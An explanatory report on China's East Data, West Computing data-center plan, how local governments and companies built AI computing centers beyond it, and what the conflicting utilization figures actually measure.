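# China's East Data, West Computing project and local data-center overbuilding

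## What the central plan directs and what it leaves to others

East Data, West Computing (东数西算, *dongshu xisuan*) is a Chinese government project to concentrate data centers in eight designated regions and send suitable computing work from the crowded east to the west, which has more land and renewable energy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central economic planning agency, leads the project and launched it with three other central departments in February 2022. Local governments and companies then built far more than the plan provided for, often outside the eight regions, and by 2024 and 2025 there were many reports of idle new AI data centers. This history can be used to test the common belief that the state plans China's AI build-out from the center.

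### Racks, chips and delay

A data center is a building that houses servers and their power supply, cooling and network links. The servers stand in metal cabinets called racks, which a developer can install and count long before they hold any servers. Ordinary servers use general-purpose processors, but AI work needs chips that do many simple calculations at once, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). Chinese policy uses the term "intelligent computing center" for a data center equipped with these chips. Some of these centers train AI models, which can take weeks, while others do inference, which means running a finished model to answer users.

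Distance matters because it delays signals. Light travels through optical fiber at roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so 1,500 kilometers of cable add at least 7.5 milliseconds each way, and detours and switches add more. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms and industry, allows delays between the main data-center zones of up to 1.5 times the theoretical minimum in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), or about 11 milliseconds each way on the same cable. That delay doesn't affect a training run or a nightly backup, but it is too long for high-frequency trading. Whether inference can tolerate it depends on the application. A chatbot often needs a second or more to write its answer, so 11 milliseconds are hardly noticeable, but a factory robot may have to react faster.

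Electricity is the other main consideration. A data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the electricity the whole site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.25, cooling and other overhead use 25 units of electricity for every 100 used by the computing equipment. A cold climate lowers PUE, which is part of the case for building in the north and west.

### How China counts capacity

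Chinese officials report computing capacity in racks or in calculations per second, and the definitions of both units vary between documents. The NDRC-led plan of November 2021 for greener data centers and 5G networks, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, defines a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts. In the same year, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization (2021) invited bids for about 30,000 standard racks of 6 kilowatts each, equivalent to about 72,000 racks under the national plan's definition.

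The phrase "in use" can also mislead. Reports from the Digital China Summit (2025) gave a national total of 10.43 million standard racks in use. In *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2023), a white paper from CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, "in use" refers to the data center, not the rack, so empty racks in a working data center also count.

Computing power is usually measured in EFLOPS, or billion billion operations per second. An official glossary of data-center terms, *名词解释*, equates one EFLOPS with about 500,000 mainstream server processors or two million laptops. Local governments often write "P" for petaflops, a thousandth of an EFLOPS. For instance, the Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a goal of 100,000 P, or 100 EFLOPS, by 2027. A machine's measured computing power depends on the precision of the numbers its chips work with. The glossary specifies 32-bit numbers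 in its efficiency formula, while the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization has set a target in 16-bit numbers. AI chips process 16-bit numbers faster, so the same machine has a higher figure by that measure.

Even national totals for computing power differ by method. CAICT gives 180 EFLOPS for 2022 when it counts computing facilities and 302 when it counts the servers that manufacturers had shipped over six years. MIIT's target for 2025 was 300, which China had already passed in 2022 by the second method.

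The dispute over idle capacity also involves the rack utilization rate (上架率), which the glossary defines as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks. A rack counts as in use even if its servers sit idle all day. The English translation of MIIT's 2023 plan confusingly renders the term as "availability rate", which to an engineer means the share of time a system is operational.

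### From the 2020 guiding opinions to the launch

Before the final sites were chosen, the NDRC aimed for around ten regional clusters, according to the Sino-German Energy Partnership's *Current Development and related policies of energy efficiency in China's data centres*. Huld, in *Eastern Data, Western Computing*, dates the project itself to the end of 2020, when the NDRC, MIIT, the internet regulator and the energy administration issued guiding opinions on a nationwide data-center system. In May 2021 the same four bodies issued an implementation plan for the hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, which named all eight and used the phrase "East Data, West Computing". The NDRC approved the plans for Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou in December 2021, as TechCentral's *China to build four mega data centre clusters* (2021) reported. The other four were approved in February 2022.

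The planners knew about overbuilding before they began. In the basic principles of the May 2021 plan, they warned against everyone rushing in at once and throwing supply and demand out of balance. The November 2021 plan put utilization in western data centers at 30 percent. Wang Jiandong of the State Information Center, a government research body, told Yang and He (2022), in *释放发展潜能 "东数西算"算力向西火热挺进*, that filling empty western data centers was one of the project's starting points. Idle capacity in the west therefore predates East Data, West Computing, and critics later blamed the project for some of what it was meant to fix.

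### Hubs, clusters and conditions

A hub is a region, sometimes spanning several provinces, and a cluster is a smaller zone within it where large data centers are meant to be located. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, lists all ten clusters, and Huld describes how work flows between hubs, drawing on an explainer on the NDRC's website.

| Hub | Cluster or clusters | Intended flow of work |
|---|---|---|
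| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | To Inner Mongolia and Gansu |
| Yangtze River Delta | Demonstration zone across parts of Shanghai, Suzhou and Jiaxing; Wuhu | To Gansu and Chengdu-Chongqing |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | To Guizhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | From the Yangtze delta; to Gansu and Guizhou |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | From the Greater Bay Area and Chengdu-Chongqing |
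| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | From Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei |
| Gansu | Qingyang | From Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze delta and Chengdu-Chongqing |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | No partner in Huld's list |

Chengdu-Chongqing lies in the west, but the May 2021 plan groups it with the three coastal hubs because it has many users. Besides moving computing from east to west, the plan involves moving some from city centers to their outskirts and hinterland. It reserves room inside cities for small data centers with a one-way delay of up to 10 milliseconds, for uses such as high-frequency trading and connected cars. Clusters may have a delay of up to 20 milliseconds, and their listed tasks include video calls, remote medicine and AI inference. The plan has Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia first take on work that doesn't need a fast response: back-office processing, offline analysis, storage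 and backup.

AI training is missing from that list. It would fit, since it doesn't need fast responses to users, but the planners of 2021 were thinking mainly of ordinary servers and stored data. MIIT's 2023 plan was the first to emphasize intelligent computing centers in the western hubs. That plan also favors "areas with a solid foundation for AI development", which could describe many large Chinese cities.

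The limits on delay look achievable. The one-way delay between hubs was below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2022, according to MIIT data in Huanqiu's *东数"真正"西算"还要过几关* (2023). If so, the harder obstacles to computing in the west for many users are the price of moving large volumes of data and the quality of the link from the hub to their premises.

The numerical conditions tightened over time. The last row of the table below comes from the July 2024 action plan on low-carbon data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, which the NDRC also led.

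| Date | PUE | Rack utilization |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | By 2025, below 1.25 in hubs and 1.3 for new large centers nationally | West to rise from 30% to over 50% by 2025; no support for new clusters or large centers in areas below 50% |
| February 2022 (approval letters, as Huld reports them) | Below 1.25 | At least 65% |
| July 2024 | By end-2025, no higher than 1.2 for hub projects and 1.25 for other new large centers | At least 60% nationally by end-2025; in principle no new clusters or large centers in cities below 50% |

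Huld explains the 65 percent as the time a data center is "operational and accessible", but this is the mistranslation described above. The figure refers to racks, and it is stricter than anything in the NDRC's two national plans. The 50 percent rule counts only data centers that have been running for at least a year, which leaves out the newest ones, where empty racks are most likely. The NDRC had to restate the rule in 2024, which suggests that some places had not followed the first version.

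In December 2023, a follow-up policy from five authorities, including the NDRC and the new National Data Bureau, set a target for the hubs to hold more than 60 percent of new national computing power by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The July 2024 plan repeats this target.

### What Beijing holds and what it does not

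The central government decides which regions are hubs and has strong influence over data centers' energy use. A large data center must pass an energy-conservation review, and the November 2021 plan offers help with energy quotas to projects inside the clusters. The same plan says that local governments may not, in principle, give preferential land or tax terms to new data centers outside the hubs. The plans also promise direct fiber links between clusters and place national internet exchange points in the hubs. A more recent plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, aims to link public computing capacity across the country by 2028.

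Provinces apply most of these rules and keep the qualifier "in principle." The Gansu provincial government's *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* (2022) forbids cities and counties, in principle, from offering preferential land or tax terms outside the Qingyang cluster. The Inner Mongolia regional government's *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024) directs large data centers to the Horinger cluster. The stated penalty for building elsewhere is the loss of support policies, so a company that can do without them may still build outside the cluster.

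The regions also drafted their own hub plans, including cluster sizes and entry standards, and submitted them to Beijing. Yang and He found the western hubs still writing those standards in June 2022, after construction had begun. Qingyang planned to add 150,000 standard racks by the end of 2023. According to the August 2025 reports from the Digital China Summit, the cluster had 31,000.

Most of the money comes from companies, in line with the November 2021 plan's stated principle of "government guides, market leads." In Horinger, 14 projects worth 68.57 billion yuan (about $10 billion) were due to start in 2022 alone, with China Telecom and China Mobile among the builders, according to China Daily's *Horinger New Area promotes data center projects* (2022). Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, later began a 100-megawatt center there, according to China Daily's *Volcano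 Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024). In Zhangjiakou, the investor behind a 20 billion yuan intelligent computing center is a renewable energy firm, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2025). But the central government owns the big telecom operators, so it can pressure them in ways it cannot pressure a private energy firm.

Beijing has less control over customers. The plans "support" the transfer of computing work that can wait, but they set no quota for how much an eastern company must send west. Buyers also choose their own chips, though Beijing has narrowed their options by restricting purchases of Nvidia's most advanced products.

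Companies and local governments have also used this freedom outside the hubs. Shanxi province has no hub, but in 2025 its city of Datong approved a substation and power lines for the second phase of a Volcano Cloud computing center. The permit, Datong Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于火山云太行算力中心项目二期工程220kV输变电工程环境影响报告表的批复* (2025), provides for two 150-megavolt-ampere transformers in service and one in reserve, enough for a very large site. In its 2026 plan, Chongqing, which has a hub, encourages companies to help build a computing base in Xinjiang, which has none.

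### Two readings of the build-out

The planners themselves give the clearest statement of the view that puts central planning first. At the launch, NDRC official Sun Wei compared the project with the canals that carry southern water north and the lines that carry western power east, and called for "integrated arrangements at the national level", in an interview on the website of the State Council of China. Sun was describing the agency's own intention, so the statement is weak evidence of what happened. If the planning view is right, new data centers should gather in the ten clusters, eastern computing work should move west, and building should stop where Beijing says it must.

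*Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in August 2026 in The Strategist, the journal of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, makes the opposing case. It argues that the project "fuelled inter-governmental competition, speculative overbuilding and fragmented infrastructure" as local officials chased investment and promotion. If this is right, provinces would duplicate one another's projects, those without a hub would build anyway, and central orders would arrive after the money was spent.

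The Uptime Institute, a data-center advisory body, describes China's efficiency policies as "dictated centrally", while regions and provinces "have the flexibility to offer incentives and set timelines". It is discussing energy efficiency, not where data centers are built, but the same division could easily apply there. Beijing would then control the design of data centers, including their power usage effectiveness (PUE), but have much less say over how many are built and when.

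The official 60 percent target is poor evidence for choosing between these accounts. In the July 2024 plan, it covers new capacity in the hub regions, which include Beijing, Shanghai and the cities around Hong Kong, where much of the industry already was. Huanqiu's 2023 article placed about 80 percent of working data centers in or near the big, developed cities. A new data center in a Shanghai suburb would count toward the target even if no computing work moved west. Construction in provinces without a hub is better evidence, as is what happened in cities that fell below the 50 percent line.

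## Why local governments and companies built beyond the plan

Shaanxi province, in the northwest, has cheap electricity but no hub under the national plan. According to The Strategist, it has built 22 large data centers and three big-data industrial parks in the past few years, backed by millions of yuan in subsidies. The Strategist attributes the construction to hopes of becoming a hub later. If so, the plan encouraged building outside the hubs by giving other provinces a reason to compete for hub status. Some of the 22 data centers may instead serve Xi'an, the provincial capital, which has more than ten million people and would need data centers anyway.

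### What an official gains

Building a data center can help a local official's career even if no one later rents the servers. Spending on buildings and equipment adds to local GDP during construction, and growth improves the official's chances of promotion. Construction grew rapidly, particularly in poorer inland provinces, according to The Strategist.

Computing is also a politically safe choice. MIIT's 2023 plan called for more of it and set national targets for each year to 2025. In *算力经济发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), CAICT credits the expansion of computing with strongly promoting GDP growth. Local governments then set their own targets. Under Chongqing's 2026 plan, the computing power that the city can schedule would more than triple between 2025 and 2027. The plan's ten numerical targets include the number of companies using computing but not a utilization rate, so officials could meet the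 capacity target with half-empty data centers.

An employee of an AI chip start-up told Pan, in *Tech war*, that provincial governments were rushing to support data centers with little thought for how they would operate. The official who approved a data center may have moved to another post by the time empty racks become obvious, a pattern that Xi Jinping later criticized.

Guizhou, one of the western hubs, has had both economic growth and heavy debt. Huawei, Tencent and Apple all have data centers there, and in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026), residents of Gui'an credited the industry with better roads and local jobs. The province's GDP grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but according to DSET, a Taiwan-based research institute, its wage growth was the second lowest in China. DSET also ranked Guizhou 30th among Chinese provinces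 for its debt-to-revenue ratio in 2024 and 27th for debt to GDP, where a higher rank number means heavier debt. According to The Strategist, the province has made no profit on its data-center expansion, and there has been corruption in its big-data industry.

Guizhou also borrowed heavily for roads and bridges, so it is hard to tell how much of the debt comes from data centers. Still, an official who served there for part of that decade would have had good growth figures to show, and could have left much of the debt to a successor.

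### What a developer gains

A developer can benefit from a data center without renting out much computing. Local governments have offered subsidies, reduced rents, tax relief and even help with housing. Cheap credit also attracts developers. Under Hangzhou's *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), the city pays up to 1.5 percentage points of the interest on loans for new computing projects worth at least 50 million yuan. The payment can't exceed half the interest or 10 million yuan a year per company. On a loan of 500 million yuan at 3 percent, a developer would owe 15 million yuan a year in interest, and the city could pay 7.5 million of it. Only projects within the city government's planned layout qualify.

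Places outside the hubs make similar offers. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, has computing subsidies, rewards for electricity use and a 2 billion yuan industry fund, which had invested 1.085 billion yuan by June 2026, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). Jiangxi has no national hub, but Jiujiang has the title of "provincial core computing hub."

Discounted electricity can be worth far more than an interest subsidy. Small solar projects in the west have sold power for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east, according to The Strategist. A data center drawing 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. If it paid 0.24 yuan less for each one, the full price difference, it would save about 210 million yuan a year. An empty building uses little electricity, so its owner saves little unless they can resell the power. MIT Technology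 Review reported in 2025 that some owners had done so.

Many of the companies and investors in the same investigation had little AI expertise and wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans, according to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025). Fang Cunbao, a data-center executive who has since left the industry, described latecomers as "just people chasing policy loopholes." This evidence, from interviews and Chinese press reports, shows that some developers had little interest in selling computing, but not how many.

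In the spring of 2023, companies raced to stockpile AI chips and build data centers to house them, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* US export controls had made Nvidia's best chips scarce in China, so a buyer could hope to resell them at a profit even if the data center failed. Equipment sellers encouraged the rush. Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center warned in April 2024 that many places were building to suit suppliers' sales plans rather than market demand. The next month Jixi, a coal-mining city in Heilongjiang province, signed a 14 billion yuan (about $2 billion) data-center deal with a construction company from Hainan, at the other end of the country.

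Companies owned by the central government also built outside the hubs, so this construction was not always a case of localities defying Beijing. State-owned China Mobile put a data center with 18,000 Chinese-made GPUs in Harbin, the capital of Heilongjiang, which also has no hub. Telecom operators accounted for more than half of the large data-center tenders in the first seven months of 2026, according to *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026).

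Other developers built because they expected real customers. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data-center capacity and rents nearly all of that capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). A developer that signs a tenant of that size can justify building without a subsidy.

### How many centers

Estimates of the number of AI data centers in the boom run from 60 to more than 500, mainly because they cover projects at different stages. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025) counted 60 completed intelligent computing centers at the end of 2023. Pan reported that CCID Consulting, a government-backed think tank, counted more than 250 built or under construction by June 2024. MIT Technology Review reported over 500 announced in 2023 and 2024 and at least 150 completed by the end of 2024. Together, these figures suggest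 that about half of the announced projects had broken ground by mid-2024 and that under a third had opened by the end of the year.

The definitions may also differ. Pan describes CCID's centers as "internet data centers", a term that normally includes ordinary data centers. But Liu (2024) reports in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* that China Telecom's research institute gave the same figure, for the same month, for intelligent computing centers alone. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 data centers of all kinds in China, so CCID's 250 almost certainly refers to AI centers. Sixth Tone dates all 500 announcements to between late 2023 and early 2024, a much shorter period than MIT Technology Review's. In every count, a small county facility and a project the size of Jixi's are each counted as one center.

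China had planned only 50 intelligent computing centers by 2025, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024). The country passed that number two years early, according to CAICT, and had three times as many by the end of 2024, according to MIT Technology Review.

### Compute vouchers

Local governments also subsidize customers through compute vouchers, which pay part of a company's or laboratory's bill for rented computing. Chengdu introduced the idea in January 2023, and Beijing, Guizhou, Qingyang, Wuhan and Wuxi followed, according to a commentary on Huanqiu, *发放算力券要算好"两本账"*. Provinces, cities and districts now issue them, and Chongqing's 2026 plan encourages its counties to do the same. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for vouchers in its *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), while Hohhot, the city next to the Horinger cluster, budgets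 50 million yuan a year, according to Lian (2026).

Computing vouchers are often rebates. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial zone known as E-Town, sets out the terms of its vouchers in *经开区2026年上半年"算力券"办事指南* (2026). Companies, public institutions and social organizations that operate in the zone can claim back up to 30 percent of what they spend on GPUs for training or using AI models. The rebate excludes storage, networking and security. Each user can receive at most 20 million yuan a year, and the zone doesn't pay out less than 10,000 yuan.

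Suppose a company in E-Town has a 10 million yuan bill for the first half of 2026, including 8 million for GPUs. It must pay the whole bill first, then apply between August 31 and September 20 with its contract, invoices and proof of payment. If the reviewers approve the full rate, it gets back 30 percent of the 8 million, or 2.4 million yuan, reducing its net cost to 7.6 million. The zone's voucher budget is 100 million yuan a year, so five companies receiving the maximum would use all of it.

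The same company would get less elsewhere. The table below applies four sets of rules to its 8 million yuan of GPU rental, assuming the company meets the local conditions and has claimed nothing else that year. The terms for Yangzhou come from Modern Express (2024), those for Jiangxi from the provincial government's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), and those for Wenzhou from the city government's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025).

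| Issuer | Share of bill | Yearly limit per user | Rebate on 8 million yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Town, Beijing | Up to 30% | 20 million yuan | 2.4 million yuan |
| Yangzhou | 30% | 2 million yuan | 2 million yuan |
| Jiangxi province | Up to 20% | 1 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Wenzhou | Up to 30% for domestic technology, 10% for other | 500,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |

The rules on providers matter more for the national market. E-Town requires only that the provider have no ties to the customer, so E-Town's vouchers could pay to rent GPUs in Inner Mongolia. The requirement stops companies from claiming subsidies for renting from themselves. In Shanghai, a provider may apply on its customers' behalf through the city's computing platform, under the 2026 notice *关于组织2026年度上海市"模塑申城"工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*.

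Other places favor local supply more openly. Jiangxi limits its computing vouchers to users registered in the province and requires providers to join the provincial platform and have "localized" service capacity. Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, subsidizes computing from officially approved public platforms under its *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）* (2025). Beijing's citywide vouchers cover only computing that meets the requirements of the city's infrastructure plan, according to the application guide, *算力券政策申报说明*.

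Such conditions could split the market by locality. Say a company in Jiangxi can rent the same computing for 100 yuan from a local provider or 85 yuan from one in Gansu. If only the local provider qualifies for a 20 percent voucher, its price falls to 80 yuan and the company stays local, so the province pays 20 yuan to keep work out of a western hub. Jiangxi's rules don't define "localized", so a Gansu provider with an office in Jiangxi might qualify. National guidelines, *全国统一大市场建设指引（试行）*, require local industrial policies to pass a fair-competition review, which gives officials a reason to keep such conditions vague.

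Local governments have a financial motive to keep computing work in their own regions. Chen Wanling and Wang Xiaochen (2024) write in *打造中国式现代化的数字基座* that regions hosting computing for others lose tax revenue to them and aren't compensated enough for the environmental burden. They propose a system for sharing the tax. Without one, a local government has good reason to build its own data center and then subsidize local companies to fill it.

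### Shatian and Jiashan

Data-center construction had reached towns and counties by 2026. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July Dongguan city announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) data and computing park in Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, for completion by 2030. Jiashan, a Zhejiang county bordering Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data center. That phase has a capacity of 15 EFLOPS, which will double when the center is finished.

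Of the two projects, only the one in Jiashan fits the national plan. Jiashan is the Jiaxing part of the Yangtze delta demonstration zone, one of the ten clusters where planners intended large data centers to be built. Shatian, in Dongguan, is in the Greater Bay Area hub, but that hub's cluster is in Shaoguan, in the north of the province. A project of that size in Dongguan goes against the policy of concentrating large data centers in clusters.

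Shatian's park may never reach its announced size. Wu counted at least 158 winning bids above 100 million yuan for data-center projects across China in the first seven months of 2026. Together they were worth just over 113 billion yuan, and Shatian's plan alone is worth almost as much. Wu also puts investment in AI computing infrastructure at 728.8 billion yuan for the first three quarters, but only 13.6 percent of those projects were operating and 71.6 percent were still in planning or preparation. Companies and local governments have therefore probably promised much of that money but not yet spent it.

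## How much capacity stood idle, and what the figures measure

The best-known figure for China's idle AI data centers is that up to 80 percent of new computing capacity was unused. MIT Technology Review published it in March 2025 and attributed it to two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. AIwire's summary of the article gives no sample, no date for the count and no definition of "unused". "Up to" also makes 80 percent the top of a range, so the figure could describe the emptiest places rather than the average.

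The other common figure comes from a July 2025 Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail, in which four unnamed sources put utilization at around 20 to 30 percent. The report concerns centers backed by local governments, but Reuters doesn't say how many centers the sources had in mind, or whether they meant racks, rented capacity or working chips. The low end of that range is consistent with the figure of 80 percent unused, but the two may not be independent, since Reuters' sources could have read the same Chinese press reports.

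Later writers changed what the numbers referred to. The Strategist compares a rate of 20 to 30 percent in some western data centers with the government's 60 percent goal. That goal is for the share of racks in use, and the lower figure may not count racks. Sixth Tone describes the same goal as getting 60 percent of China's data centers online, which is a different measure.

An even lower figure, under 5 percent, comes from a State Information Center report on cloud computing that Pan cited in 2024. It measures central-processor utilization in privately held servers. It is therefore weak evidence of how heavily AI chips were used, although it appeared in an article about a glut of AI data centers.

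Reuters found firmer evidence of trouble in government procurement documents than the utilization estimates provide, because canceled projects can be counted. The documents showed 11 cancellations of data-center projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025. State investment in such projects also rose, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, so cancellations would probably have risen anyway.

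### Three measures of use

In November 2026, Zheng Zheng, deputy general manager of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication, proposed measuring data-center use in three stages, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). The stages are how much of a center's rack space is filled, how much capacity has been allocated to customers, and how much capacity is doing productive work. Zheng wanted the third, effective utilization, to be the ultimate test.

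In a hypothetical data center with 1,000 identical racks, servers fill 700, or 70 percent. Customers have rented 60 percent of that capacity, equal to 420 racks. Half of what they rent is doing useful work, which is equal to 210 racks, or 21 percent of the site. The operator can truthfully report 70 percent, which is above every national threshold, even though a journalist could accurately describe the site as 79 percent idle.

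The stages also call for different remedies. Empty racks need servers, unrented servers need customers, and rented servers that do little need better software or scheduling. A rule about racks affects only the first stage, and an operator could satisfy it by buying servers that no one wants to rent.

A center can train a model day and night, with every chip rented, and still fall well short of 100 percent on some measures. Engineers often judge training by model FLOPS utilization (MFU), the number of calculations a training run performs divided by the number its chips could theoretically perform in the same time. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another. In a November 2025 report on AI computing centers, CAICT found that an MFU of 40 to 50 percent was very good in practice.

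Average GPU utilization in conventional AI centers is usually below 30 percent, according to China Mobile's research institute, cited in TMTPost's *告别"堆卡"* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret because it could be MFU, in which case it is mediocre but not disastrous, or the share of time that the chips are running, in which case they are idle most of the day.

| Figure | Origin | What it counts |
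|---|---|---|
| 30% in use | NDRC-led plan, November 2021 | Racks in western data centers |
| Under 5% in use | State Information Center, cited by Pan in 2024 | Central processors in privately held servers |
| Up to 80% unused | Chinese press, via MIT Technology Review, March 2025 | New computing resources, measure not stated |
| 20–30% in use | Four unnamed Reuters sources, July 2025 | Not stated |
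| Usually under 30% in use | China Mobile's research institute, cited by TMTPost in 2026 | GPUs in conventional AI centers |

CAICT reports that utilization varies widely between centers, which any average would hide. It says that those led by local governments or state-owned investment companies in particular need to become more useful. But it also describes a center in Ningbo that has had over 80 percent of its computing power in use since it opened in January 2023, and another in the small Hubei city of Lichuan that was more than 80 percent full within three months. CAICT chose both as success stories, so they show only that a local center can find customers.

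### Why the chips stood idle

Training a large model means splitting its calculations among thousands of chips, which exchange results after every step. If some chips are slower, the rest have to wait. If the chips come from different makers, they may also need different software, and getting them to share a job can take months of engineering. Many Chinese centers have both Nvidia chips and local ones such as Huawei's Ascend, according to Reuters.

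Policy contributed to this problem. Many government-backed projects had tacit orders to prefer Chinese chips, according to Pan. A former manager at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, told Pan that these chips worked only with certain models. A company that wanted to run a foreign model needed Nvidia chips, so it couldn't use the government's centers, even if they were empty.

Good engineering can overcome much of this. China Telecom and China Mobile have both trained large models on clusters of about 10,000 Chinese chips, according to CAICT. In the Shaoguan cluster, engineers tuned the software for a large DeepSeek model on Ascend chips and raised output per chip by 2.5 to 4.3 times. A center with the same hardware but without such engineers could sell less than half as much computing.

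Many centers were also too small to train large models. CAICT estimates that training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns) from scratch requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, and it reports that OpenAI used 25,000 Nvidia chips for 100 days to train GPT-4. A local center with 0.01 EFLOPS can't train a model of that size, and one with 0.1 EFLOPS is suited only to running finished models or fine-tuning existing ones for particular tasks.

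Fine-tuning makes up about 90 percent of training projects, according to CAICT, but the initial training of a large model takes 90 to 99 percent of the computing that goes into it. Small centers could therefore suit most customers but be unable to meet most of the demand for computing. Linking them may help. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across sites 300 kilometers apart at over 95 percent of the efficiency of a single cluster, but that was a technical trial by a telecom operator with its own network.

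Remote locations explain less of the idle capacity than critics often suggest. AIwire and The Strategist both argue that distant centers are at a disadvantage because inference needs fast connections. But CAICT allows about 50 milliseconds for text chat, 100 for spoken conversation with a robot and 200 for generating images or video. The links between hubs, mostly within 20 milliseconds, would be fast enough for all three. A project manager told Reuters that many remote centers still didn't meet the 20-millisecond limit. This is possible because a center outside the main network can have a much worse connection than the nearest hub.

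The Strategist says remote centers also had to spend more on data transmission and struggled to find skilled workers and local customers. These problems matter less to a large company that brings its own staff and work. In June 2026, DeepSeek chose Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, for a one-gigawatt computing base, according to TMTPost. Electricity there and in other parts of the northwest can cost 0.25 to 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 on the east coast.

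Inexperienced operators made the other problems worse. By September 2024, Chinese media investigations had found that data-center companies lacked the skills for complex AI work and had overestimated demand, according to Data Center Knowledge. After installing servers, an operator must keep the cluster stable for weeks, restart failed jobs and adapt customers' software. Zheng suggests judging operators by the number of days between signing a contract and running the customer's first production task reliably. A new owner from property or construction would probably do badly on that test.

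DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the computing cost, and anyone could download it. Many smaller companies gave up training their own large models and adapted DeepSeek's instead, according to Sixth Tone. This hurt centers whose main business was renting out large groups of chips for training.

However, R1 came too late to be the original cause. Shan Zhiguang warned of a glut in April 2024, and reports of idle centers appeared that autumn. AIwire reported that of the more than 140 companies that registered to build large models in 2024, only about 10 percent were still active by the end of the year, before R1's release. R1 also brought some centers new work. Lichuan's center deployed every version of DeepSeek's model in February 2025, and running DeepSeek for local users became part of its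 business.

### Shortage in 2026

Companies measure demand for running models in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. China's daily use passed 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024, according to National Data Bureau figures in TMTPost's article. Much of the growth came from AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and call the model at each one. In one experiment that TMTPost cites, agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens on a coding task as a chat about code did.

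Moonshot AI stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions within 48 hours of releasing its K3 model because it had run out of computing capacity, TMTPost reports. Zhipu, another model developer, raised its prices by about 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and use still grew by about 400 percent. If higher costs alone had driven up the price, use should have fallen.

Many older chips remained underused. In July, *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reported a shortage of advanced capacity while some lower- and mid-tier capacity had too little work. Liang blamed incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between buyers and sellers. Zheng also said in November that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time."

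Zheng describes mismatches of chip type, place and time. A mismatch in time can produce both a shortage and low utilization in the same building. Suppose a center is full for eight hours a day and runs at 10 percent for the other sixteen. Its average utilization is 40 percent, but it turns customers away at peak hours. Lower prices at night could shift some less urgent work to those hours, but Zheng says the market lacks such pricing. TMTPost, however, reports that some platforms have begun offering night discounts.

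### What prices show

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all raised cloud computing prices during the year, with some increases above 30 percent, according to Economic Daily's *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (2026). CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) puts the largest increase by June at 34 percent among Chinese and foreign providers. It attributes the increases to supply-chain costs, so they aren't purely a sign of demand.

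Rents for individual chips would be better evidence, but no reliable public series covers the whole period. CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) reports that the monthly rent of a server with Nvidia H100 chips in the region around Beijing rose 48 percent, from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November. For a standard eight-chip server, that is an increase from roughly 11 yuan per chip-hour to 16. The article gives figures for only these two months and draws on brokerage research that is optimistic about rental companies. H100s are also scarce in China, so their rent could rise while Chinese chips go unrented.

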